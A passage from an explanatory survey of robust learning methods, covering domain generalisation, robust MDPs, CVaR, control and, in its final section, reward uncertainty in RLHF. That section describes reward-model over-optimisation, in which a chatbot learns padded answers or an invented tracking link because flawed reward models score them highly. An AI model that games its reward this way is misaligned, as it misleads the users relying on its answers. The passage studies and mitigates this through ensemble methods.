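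*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare such methods under the same conditions. DomainBed trains each method on all but one environment, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every environment. The table shows accuracy under two ways of choosing settings such as $\beta$.

| Method | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test environment | Average of seven datasets, chosen on training | Average of seven datasets, chosen on test |
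|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 57.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 67.0% | 65.6% | 68.2% |

V-REx's advantage on the digits almost disappears when its settings are chosen without data from the test environment. Models that use colour score well on a validation set taken from the training environments, so choosing settings with that set works against the purpose of V-REx. On average across the seven datasets, ERM was slightly better whether settings were chosen with data from the training environments or the test environment. V-REx was also one of the methods tested in TableShift, where no method consistently beat the baselines.

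Without target data, researchers can try to imitate a shift within the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does this to choose the radius of a DRO method that allows for changes within groups as well as in their proportions. It arranges each group's records along a line so that similar records are close together, then holds out the 20% at one end and trains on the rest. It repeats this at the other end, then picks the radius with the highest accuracy on the smallest group. This is better than setting the radius arbitrarily, but the held-out records still come from the original population, so the procedure can't account for a new relationship between inputs and outcomes.

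### Large pretrained models

Pretrained models are another way to handle missing information, because they bring some knowledge from outside the training data. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned each row of census data into a sentence and used a language model to convert it into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings and compared it with other methods, including five kinds of DRO, on 7,650 shifts between states.

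On the 500 shifts with the strongest Y|X component, the embeddings raised the small network's F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) by 2.4 points for predicting income and 9.9 points for predicting whether someone had moved house. They lowered the score for predicting public health insurance.

Using a few labelled cases from the target state improved results more reliably. Fine-tuning the network on 32 of them raised the score for health insurance by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest shifts, compared with 1.2 points across all shifts in that task. The fine-tuned network beat XGBoost, a leading tree ensemble, by 2.2 points on the hardest shifts. All the methods had already used another 32 labelled cases from the target to choose their settings, so these results don't cover the case where no target data is available. Still, someone who can collect 64 cases in a new state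 would probably gain more from using them this way than from refining an ambiguity set.

Robust training has had more success with recent models designed for tables. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) mainly studies TabPFN-3, a model that predicts the labels of new rows from a table of labelled rows, without separate training for each task. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90 per cent of the labelled rows, its accuracy averaged about 66 per cent across groups but was only 31 per cent on the worst group.

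Kim and colleagues assumed that the true groups were unknown, so they clustered the model's internal representations of the rows within each label and applied group DRO to the clusters. Their preferred version fine-tunes only 8,320 parameters, which control the attention weight on each labelled row when the model predicts the label of a new row. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five datasets, which was 47.9 per cent without any fine-tuning.

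| Parameters trained | Fine-tuning with ERM | Fine-tuning with group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Final prediction module (0.8% of the model) | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Attention scaling (0.016% of the model) | 47.3% | 72.6% |

Most of the gain came from the objective, since group DRO added at least 20 points regardless of how much of the model was trained. The same approach added 15 to 22 points on four other pretrained models. Average accuracy across groups also rose, from 73.8 to 79.3 per cent for TabPFN-3.

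These results are consistent with the earlier account of why reweighting fails. Kim and colleagues give the model some of the labelled rows as examples and calculate its losses on others, so it can't get a low loss just by looking up the answers. Group DRO therefore probably still has errors to correct, even when almost all the parameters can change. In the simulation, the share of a typical minority case's attention that went to labelled rows from its own group rose from 23 to 56 per cent.

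Two features of the test may make the gain look larger than it would be in practice. The average gives every group equal weight, but larger groups would count for more in most deployments. Each group is also defined partly by its label, so a model that doesn't predict the rarer label often enough does badly on several groups. Some of the improvement may come from predicting that label more often, which simple rebalancing might also achieve.

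The gains were smaller on the census income data, and in one state the method backfired. The table shows worst-group accuracy for TabPFN-3.

| Training and test states | Original model | Group DRO with estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% |
| Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |
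| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |

Group DRO made results worse in both tests that used training data from Massachusetts, where the original model already had its best worst-group results. This is possibly because the clusters with the highest losses there didn't match the groups used in the evaluation, so the method reduced accuracy on those groups to improve it on others. A second robust objective, based on mixtures of predictions from different subsets of the training data, also did worse than the original model in both tests, but by less. Checking worst-group accuracy before deployment would have revealed the problem, but that requires the group labels that the method was designed to work without.

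## Control and reinforcement learning under changed dynamics

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, their costs, and the *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of moving to each next state. A *policy* chooses an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a low expected total cost, usually by trial and error in a simulator.

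The transition probabilities may differ in deployment, for example because a robot carries a heavier load. The earlier risk measures and robust rules still apply, but small changes can now add up over many steps, so it matters whether the imagined opponent can interfere at every step or has a fixed budget for the whole run.

### An opponent at every step

A *robust MDP* has an ambiguity set of transition probabilities for each state and action, and the policy minimises the expected total cost under the worst choices from these sets. In the usual *rectangular* version, an opponent chooses the probabilities afresh at every step, regardless of its earlier choices, so a planner can work backwards from the end one step at a time. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) note in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* that robust MDPs without this structure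 can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves them efficiently in general.

Suppose a courier route has two legs. Each takes 10 minutes, or 30 if jammed, and has an independent 10 per cent chance of a jam. The average trip takes 24 minutes. If an opponent can make any event on a leg up to ten times as likely, it can make both jams certain, and the worst case is 60 minutes. The chance of two jams on one trip then rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, a hundredfold increase, even though the limit on each leg is tenfold.

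A risk measure applied at each step gives the same answer. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR of the second leg is 30 minutes. Adding this to the time for the first leg and taking the CVaR again gives 60 minutes. In 2012, Takayuki Osogami showed that applying coherent risk measures step by step is equivalent in general to solving robust MDPs with rectangular sets.

### One budget for the whole trip

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved a similar result for the CVaR of the *total* cost $C$. Let $\delta_t$ be the factor by which the opponent multiplies the probability of the transition at step $t$. Then

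$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)=\sup_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta\ \text{ on every trajectory},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average under the changed probabilities.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the opponent multiplies the probability of the whole trajectory by $\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T$. This factor is non-negative, averages 1 and never exceeds $\eta$, which are the conditions in the earlier formula for CVaR, with trajectories in place of single cases. Conversely, any factor on trajectories that meets these conditions splits into factors for each step, as long as the opponent's choice at each step can depend on the trajectory so far.

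On the two-leg route with $\eta=10$, the opponent can make a jam certain on the first leg, but this uses the whole budget. The second leg then averages 12 minutes as before, for a total of 42 minutes. The table extends the example to longer routes.

| Legs | Average time | CVaR of the total, $\alpha=0.1$ | Worst case with a cap of 10 on each leg | Average time if jams become twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
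| 2 | 24 | 42 | 60 | 28 |
| 10 | 120 | 157 | 300 | 140 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,310 | 3,000 | 1,400 |

Chow and colleagues rightly criticise the per-step version as very conservative, since it assumes a jam on all 100 legs. However, the CVaR of the total gives less protection as the route gets longer, because independent jams average out. The worst tenth of 100-leg trips take only 9 per cent longer than the average trip, but the average rises by 17 per cent if jams become twice as common everywhere.

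A lasting change in conditions affects every step, so a per-step opponent models it better if the cap is realistic. With a cap of 2 on each leg, the worst case for 100 legs is exactly the 1,400 minutes in the last column. This shift makes a trip with 100 jams $2^{100}$ times as likely, so a shared budget would have to be enormous to contain it.

Because the budget is shared, the right amount of caution also changes during the trip. Chow and colleagues use a recursion that multiplies the CVaR level by the factor the opponent has just used. After a jam on the first leg of the two-leg route, the level rises from 0.1 to 1, so the driver minimises the average time for the rest of the trip. The policy therefore has to track the level as well as the van's location. The recursion gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy, but Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that using it to choose a policy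 can miss the best one.

### A map with moved obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. On each move, the vehicle had a 5 per cent chance of going to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. A move cost 1, a collision cost 40 and ended the run, and each step reduced the weight of later costs by 5 per cent.

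A risk-neutral policy and a CVaR policy with $\alpha=0.11$, both trained on the original map, each ran 20 times on each of 20 new maps. On the new maps, each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5 of its 400. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the CVaR policy.

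The difference is only 4 per cent, but it probably understates the detour. The start and destination are 48 cells apart, so these costs must have been discounted. Without discounting, the CVaR route would be about ten moves, or roughly a fifth, longer.

This shift suits the method well. The random moves could already cause collisions when the vehicle passed close to an obstacle, and CVaR gave those collisions extra weight, so the policy kept its distance. That distance also protected the vehicle when obstacles moved by one cell. The theorem doesn't cover this shift, because entering a free cell on the original map had zero probability of causing a collision, and reweighting can't make that probability positive.

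A new obstacle in the middle of the longer route, or a fault that could happen anywhere, would be a less favourable test. If every move carried an additional 1 per cent chance of a breakdown, the ten extra moves would raise the failure rate by about 6 percentage points.

The risk-neutral policy also had fairly little incentive to avoid collisions, because discounting reduced the total cost of a run that ended in a collision after 30 moves to about 24, not much more than that of a successful run. Chow and colleagues chose the penalty partly to limit computing time. A higher penalty might have made the risk-neutral policy keep its distance too, so the test doesn't show that CVaR was necessary. The 400 runs also cover only 20 changes to one map.

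### Exponential cost and H-infinity control

Control engineers had found a similar link between risk and robustness decades earlier, using entropic risk. Suppose a drone is one metre off its line. It steers back by $u$ metres, and a random gust then pushes it $w$ metres further away (or back, if $w$ is negative). The cost is

$$L=u^2+(1-u+w)^2.$$

If the gusts average zero and have standard deviation $s$, the average cost is $u^2+(1-u)^2+s^2$, so the best correction is half a metre whatever the value of $s$. The best policy is also independent of the noise level in longer problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, independent zero-mean noise and a state that the controller can observe. More noise raises the average cost of every policy, but the ordinary controller has no regret.

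Minimising entropic risk leads to a larger correction. For normal gusts, it amounts to minimising

$$u^2+\frac{(1-u)^2}{1-2\theta s^2}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\theta=1$, the drone steers back by two thirds of a metre. A game without probabilities gives the same answer. The opponent chooses the gust but pays $w^2/(2\theta s^2)$ for it, which is $2w^2$ here, so the problem is

$$\min_u\max_w\big\{u^2+(1-u+w)^2-2w^2\big\}.$$

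The value of this game is about 0.67, so the drone's cost can't exceed $0.67+2w^2$ for any gust. *H-infinity control* designs controllers with this kind of guarantee, keeping the total cost below a fixed amount plus $\gamma^2$ times the total squared disturbance. Raising $\theta$ lowers $\gamma^2$ until the entropic risk becomes infinite. David Jacobson connected exponential costs to such games in 1973, and Keith Glover and John Doyle connected them to H-infinity control in 1988.

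The larger correction adds about 0.06 to the average cost at every noise level, so it doesn't protect against noisier gusts if average cost is what matters. It helps if an unexpected steady wind pushes the drone away from the line, or if an error in the drone model has the same effect. With a wind that adds half a metre to the error, the cost excluding the gusts' contribution is 1.25 with the ordinary correction and 1.14 with the larger one.

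Entropic risk also avoids the choice between a per-step and a shared budget. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so without discounting, the risk of the total cost equals the risk calculated step by step. The opponent's penalty splits the same way, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two trajectory distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

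### Penalising the variance of returns

*Mean-variance reinforcement learning* minimises $\mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\mathrm{Var}[C]$, where $C$ is the total cost. If no reweighting factor is negative, the earlier equivalence with a chi-square penalty also holds for trajectories, so the policy also guards against a moderate increase in the frequency of high-cost runs.

When a factor does turn negative, the policy may waste time deliberately. Suppose the first leg of a trip takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, and the driver can then wait five minutes. With $\lambda=0.1$, the first leg scores $30+10=40$. If the driver waits whenever the leg was quick, the mean rises to 32.5 but the variance falls from 100 to 56.25, and the score improves to 38.1. A driver who recalculated the score after a quick leg would see no reason to wait, so the plan that was best before departure is no longer best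 partway through the trip. Variance therefore doesn't fit the usual step-by-step methods of reinforcement learning.

Mou and colleagues tested a mean-variance learner outside its training data in the share-price experiment described earlier, but the results were mixed and provide little evidence about robots or vehicles. Chow and colleagues did not include a mean-variance policy in their test with moved obstacles, so that test doesn't show whether a variance penalty would also have kept the vehicle at a safe distance.

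### Disagreement among value estimates

A variance penalty can also apply to estimates instead of outcomes. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network with ten output branches. Each branch estimated $Q^k(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. During training, the policy chose actions using

$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q^k(s,a)\big],$$

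with $\lambda=0.1$. The variance here measures disagreement between the branches. A fair bet of 10 units has a variance of 100, but if every branch knows that the odds are even, they all estimate its value as 0 and the penalty is zero. An action that always pays the same amount has no variance, but it incurs a penalty if half the branches estimate its value as 1 and the other half as −1.

This penalty therefore addresses model uncertainty, whereas mean-variance learning addresses outcome risk. But the branches disagree less as training data accumulate, and branches trained in the same simulator can agree on predictions that are wrong in deployment. Ensembles of reward models for language models have the same problem.

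Pan and colleagues also trained an adversary to reduce the driver's reward in a simulated racing car. The adversary controlled the car for one action after every ten by the driver, and preferred actions on which its own estimates differed. They tested each driver without interference, with random actions and with a trained adversary. The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, where zero is best.

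| Training | No interference | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten branches | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten branches, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| The same with the disagreement penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten branches, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| The same with the disagreement terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

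When the driver trained with random actions, the penalty on disagreement more than halved the crash penalty under random interference but barely helped against the adversary. The results in the last row are much better, but Pan and colleagues made both the driver avoid disagreement and the adversary seek it, so either change could explain the improvement. In the tests, the driver acted on the average of the ten estimates without the penalty, so the benefit must have come from the penalty's effect on training. The tests also used the same form of interference as training, one action after every ten, so the results don't show how the driver would handle a wet road or worn brakes.

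### Risk aversion over possible models

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) treats outcome risk and model uncertainty separately. At each step, an inner risk measure summarises the possible costs under one set of transition probabilities. An outer risk measure then summarises the results over all the transition probabilities that remain plausible given the data. With CVaR as the outer measure, the method concentrates on the least favourable models without assuming the worst one.

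One test is a betting game. A player sees how many of ten coins came up heads, then bets a dollar that the next toss of all ten will have more heads, bets that it will have fewer, or doesn't bet. A tie loses the bet. In training, each coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads. The policy with the best average result bets unless it sees exactly six heads, while a policy that minimises CVaR over the worst half of outcomes also declines to bet at five and seven. It is easy to calculate each policy's average winnings per round for coins with a different chance of heads.

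| Chance of heads | Best average policy | CVaR policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −\$0.14 | −\$0.05 |
| 50% | \$0.24 | \$0.23 |
| 60% (training) | \$0.35 | \$0.25 |
| 70% | \$0.20 | \$0.21 |
| 90% | −\$0.30 | −\$0.24 |

The CVaR policy loses less after a large shift mainly because it bets less often. It still makes bets that would be safe under the training odds, such as betting on fewer heads after seeing eight, and these usually lose when 90 per cent of tosses are heads. Neither policy accounts for the possibility that its odds are wrong.

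Han and colleagues tested the outer risk measure by training policies for 2,000 steps, averaging the results over 50 runs, and comparing the worst performance over several ranges of coins. In every range, CVaR over the worst 60 per cent of models gave lower costs than averaging over models. They also compared it with robust methods that use Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein sets. When the coins changed only slightly, policies that were nearly optimal in training kept their advantage over these robust methods. With the largest changes, all the methods did about equally badly. The robust methods had an advantage only when the change roughly matched the radius of their sets.

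The protection from the outer measure is also temporary. Han and colleagues prove that the plausible models converge to the training probabilities as data accumulate, as in the earlier Bayesian portfolio example. They suggest stopping training early to preserve some robustness. That might help, but the amount of protection would then depend on how long training lasted.

Han and colleagues' second test is a shop that decides when to restock and how much stock to hold. Demand in training is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. Under the ordinary policy, the shop restocks to 8 units when it has 2 or fewer left. Minimising CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes raises that threshold to 5 but leaves the restocking level at 8. The robust policy with a Kullback–Leibler set raises the threshold to 4 and lowers the restocking level to 7. When Han and colleagues shifted demand towards high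 or low values, their method did better than both robust methods, and using CVaR as the outer measure improved it further.

An application to option hedging gave the opposite result. The seller of an option adjusted its holding of the underlying shares each month to offset what it might owe the buyer. On one Chinese share index, the total loss was 401 yuan with CVaR over models and 96 with an average over models, compared with 455 for a standard hedging formula. On a second index, the losses were 190, 99 and 253, respectively. Each figure comes from a single option over one year, so the test can't show which method is safer in general, but it does show that caution about the model can increase losses in a year when the feared conditions don't occur.

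### How much robustness to train for

Ghosh and colleagues varied the radius directly in a small four-player game. Each player chooses a safe or a risky action. When more players take the risk, the reward can be higher, but the group is more likely to fall into a trap. If all four take it, the chance of the trap is 60 per cent in training and 100 per cent after the larger shift in the table. If all four play safe, the chance is zero in both cases.

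| Training radius | Average return, no shift | Average return, larger shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

A radius of 0.1 provided most of the benefit, although the shift was 0.4. A larger radius than necessary did little harm. This resembles the earlier result that adding a little robustness reduces performance only slightly, but here the reason is probably the safe action. Once the players had moved far enough towards it, more pessimism gave them little reason to move further. In a task without a safe option, too large a radius could do more harm.

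The test also used only three training runs per setting, and the standard deviations are large (0.137 for the return of 0.262, for example). Only one transition in each game can lead to the trap, so the results can't show how a per-step opponent performs over a long run. The method assumes that the worst case involves no states that are impossible in training, because the players could never learn about such states from experience.

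### Randomised physics and generated bad runs

Robotics researchers often use *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physics during training. A designer chooses ranges for quantities such as mass and friction, and the policy learns to do well on average over simulators drawn from those ranges. The ranges can include conditions absent from existing logs, as long as the designer thinks of them.

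Domain randomisation averages over models, robust training uses the worst model, and CVaR over models lies between them. Suppose the drone's designer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a steady wind that pushes the drone another half metre off its line. The table gives the average cost of each correction, again excluding the gusts' contribution.

| Training method | Correction | Cost with no wind | Cost with the expected wind | Cost with the opposite wind |
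|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 0.50 m | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.55 m | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| CVaR over the worst 40% of simulators | 0.63 m | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Exponential cost, $\theta=1$ | 0.67 m | 0.56 | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| Worst simulator | 0.75 m | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.63 |

Methods that compensate more in advance for the wind the designer expected do worse in the opposite wind. The exponential cost has the same problem even without input from the designer, because the gust that would do the most harm also pushes the drone away from its line.

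In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train a policy on difficult trajectories generated by a learned model. The model is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it to produce a whole trajectory of states and actions. At each stage, they steer the trajectory towards a low reward. They split CVaR's limit of $1/\alpha$ equally among the $N$ stages, allowing a factor of up to $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$ at each, so that no trajectory becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as under the unsteered model.

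Experiments on simulated robots compared the steered method with others by training for 1.5 million steps and then changing quantities such as mass, friction and gravity. The steered method did better than domain randomisation and worst-case training in all the environments, and matched or beat ordinary training in most. But the methods' average returns, shown below, already differed greatly before the physics changed.

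| Training method | Hopper | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model steered towards low reward | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| Diffusion model without this steering | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| Worst-case training | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |
| CVaR constraint | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| Ordinary training (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |

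The policy from worst-case training hardly learned to control the hopper, so its poor results under changed physics are weak evidence of how worst-case training performs when it works. Some of the diffusion model's lead over domain randomisation probably comes from its being a better way to learn, since it had higher returns on all three robots even without steering.

The comparison between the two diffusion methods, one steered towards bad runs and one not, is more informative. On the hopper, the unsteered version did slightly better under the original physics but worse under some of the changes. On a simulated arm, the difference was small. Steering therefore seems to add some robustness of its own.

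The steered method's returns still fell in some environments under the most extreme changes, though they stayed above those of the other methods. Foffano and colleagues suggest this was because the generated runs, while difficult, still had to be plausible under the training physics. A designer who expected much stronger gravity could include it in domain randomisation, but a model trained only on normal gravity would seldom generate it.

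## Reward uncertainty in language-model training

Training a language model can itself cause distribution shift, whereas in the driving and robot experiments researchers changed the environment after training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has little relevant data for scoring them.

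Most reward models give each answer a score $r$ and estimate the chance that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ as $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. A lead of 3 points gives an estimated chance of about 95 per cent.

### How optimisation changes the answers

Suppose the courier firm trains a chatbot that pads 1 per cent of its answers with polite repetition. Customers would rate an ordinary answer 3 and a padded one 1. The reward model also gives ordinary answers 3 but gives padded ones 6. On a random sample of answers, its score is right 99 per cent of the time.

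The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. With $n=64$, the chance that at least one answer is padded is $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47 per cent, so customers would get a padded answer almost half the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. To limit the change, developers usually subtract $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new chatbot and the original from the average score. The chatbot that maximizes this objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. The share of padded answers rises from 1 per cent to 17 per cent at $\beta=1$ and to 80 per cent at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.5$, the average score rises from 3.03 to 5.41, while the average customer rating falls from 2.98 to 1.39.

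These factors have the same form as the worst-case distribution behind entropic risk, with the score in place of the loss. Training favours answers with high scores, whether the scores come from quality or from error. The resulting change in the answers is an X-shift for the reward model, whose inputs are prompts and answers. Developers can limit the size of this shift through $n$ or $\beta$, whereas an investor cannot control how much a market changes.

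*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller *proxy* models on its preferences. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), as a language model trained on a proxy diverged from its original version, its gold score rose with the square root of the divergence and then declined, which is called *over-optimisation*.

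### Three ways to combine reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and compare their scores. With scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for an answer, the common rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:}\quad & \bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i\\
\text{variance penalty:}\quad & \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2\\
\text{minimum:}\quad & \min_i R_i
\end{aligned}$$

As in the racing-car experiment, the variance measures disagreement between models. Taking the minimum over the $k$ reward models is a robust rule whose uncertainty set contains those models.

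Suppose the firm has three reward models, and a customer asks where a parcel is. One answer is correct, and another gives an invented tracking link. Only the third reward model has learned to mark down invented links.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented link | 6, 6, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

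Of the first two answers, the mean selects the one with the invented link, while the other rules select the correct one. If the padded answer is also available, every rule selects it. All three models overrate the padded answer in the same way, so there is no disagreement to penalise and raising $\lambda$ makes no difference.

The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a model could add 10 to every score for that prompt and fit the data equally well. If the third model did this, its scores would be 13 for the correct answer and 10 for the invented link. The minimum would then come from the other models, and both cautious rules would pick the invented link. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps each pair's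 scores centred near zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from entropic risk. Written for rewards instead of losses, with $\tau=1/\theta$, the formula is

$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\tau}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the minimum as $\tau$ falls to zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance, and exactly so if the scores follow a normal distribution. For the invented link, the exact and approximate values are 3.58 and 3.60 at $\tau=10$, but 0.55 and −4 at $\tau=0.5$. The −4 is below every model's score, so no weighting of the models can produce it.

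Like the mean-variance objective, the variance penalty can reject an answer that every model prefers. With $\lambda=0.5$, an answer that three models score 4, 4 and 10 gets a penalized score of 2, while an answer that all three score 3 gets 3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form for small ensembles, because a handful of models gives poor estimates of skew and tails. The variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error that they put at about 71 per cent for five models.

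The paper, which is theoretical, also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't imply caution. A Bayesian version of the derivation reverses the signs and scores the invented link at 5.6 when $\tau=1$, above its mean of 4. The case for the pessimistic version is that training selects for answers whose scores are too high.

### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules in a similar synthetic set-up. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

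"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models using best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Answers were then scored by a gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy by up to about 30 per cent without label noise, and by up to about 75 per cent with it. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores didn't.

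Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a divergence penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored answers obtained with an ensemble higher than those obtained with a single proxy. These results are for noisy labels, and a rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

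| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M proxies | Best-of-n, 1.3B proxies | Reinforcement learning, 7M | Reinforcement learning, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 61.3% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone provided most of the gain in best-of-n, but more than half of the gain in reinforcement learning came from the penalty. A separate measurement suggests that the penalty helped there because training on the mean moved the model towards answers that some proxies overrated. With noisy labels, the variance between proxies grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning on the mean, but by only about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of 0.1.

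The label noise in this test suits ensembles well because it makes the proxies less precise without consistently favouring a bad kind of answer. If people prefer an answer with probability $p$, flipping a quarter of the labels at random changes the recorded rate to $0.25+0.5p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. If the annotators all liked padding, however, every proxy would learn the same error.

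### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully. For the third, summarising news, they trained the reward models to recognise whether a summary was consistent with its source. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles in which each member came from a different one.

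The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, but they differed widely in which new answers they would reward. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 per cent if they didn't.

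With best-of-64 and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3 per cent when they shared pretraining and 90.0 per cent when they were pretrained separately. With separate pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation (used here instead of the variance) from the average gave 89.5 per cent, and taking the minimum score gave 88.3 per cent. Whether the models shared pretraining mattered more than which rule combined their scores. The two cautious rules slightly outperformed averaging only with smaller reward models, which is compatible with Coste and colleagues' results if small models make larger individual errors.

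The penalties stopped working when reinforcement learning used the smallest reward models and was only lightly constrained. The table shows the average score that a larger reward model gave to the helpfulness answers.

| Divergence penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining, mean | Shared pretraining, mean minus SD | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
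| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

All five methods did worse when the divergence penalty fell from 0.05 to 0.025. Subtracting the standard deviation helped a little with shared pretraining but worsened results with separate pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the answers. About 8 per cent of the helpfulness answers in the human data were lists, compared with roughly half after reinforcement learning with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, while news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent any of this, because all their members rewarded the same features. Reward models can score borderline answers differently yet err in the same direction on answers far from anything in their training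 data.

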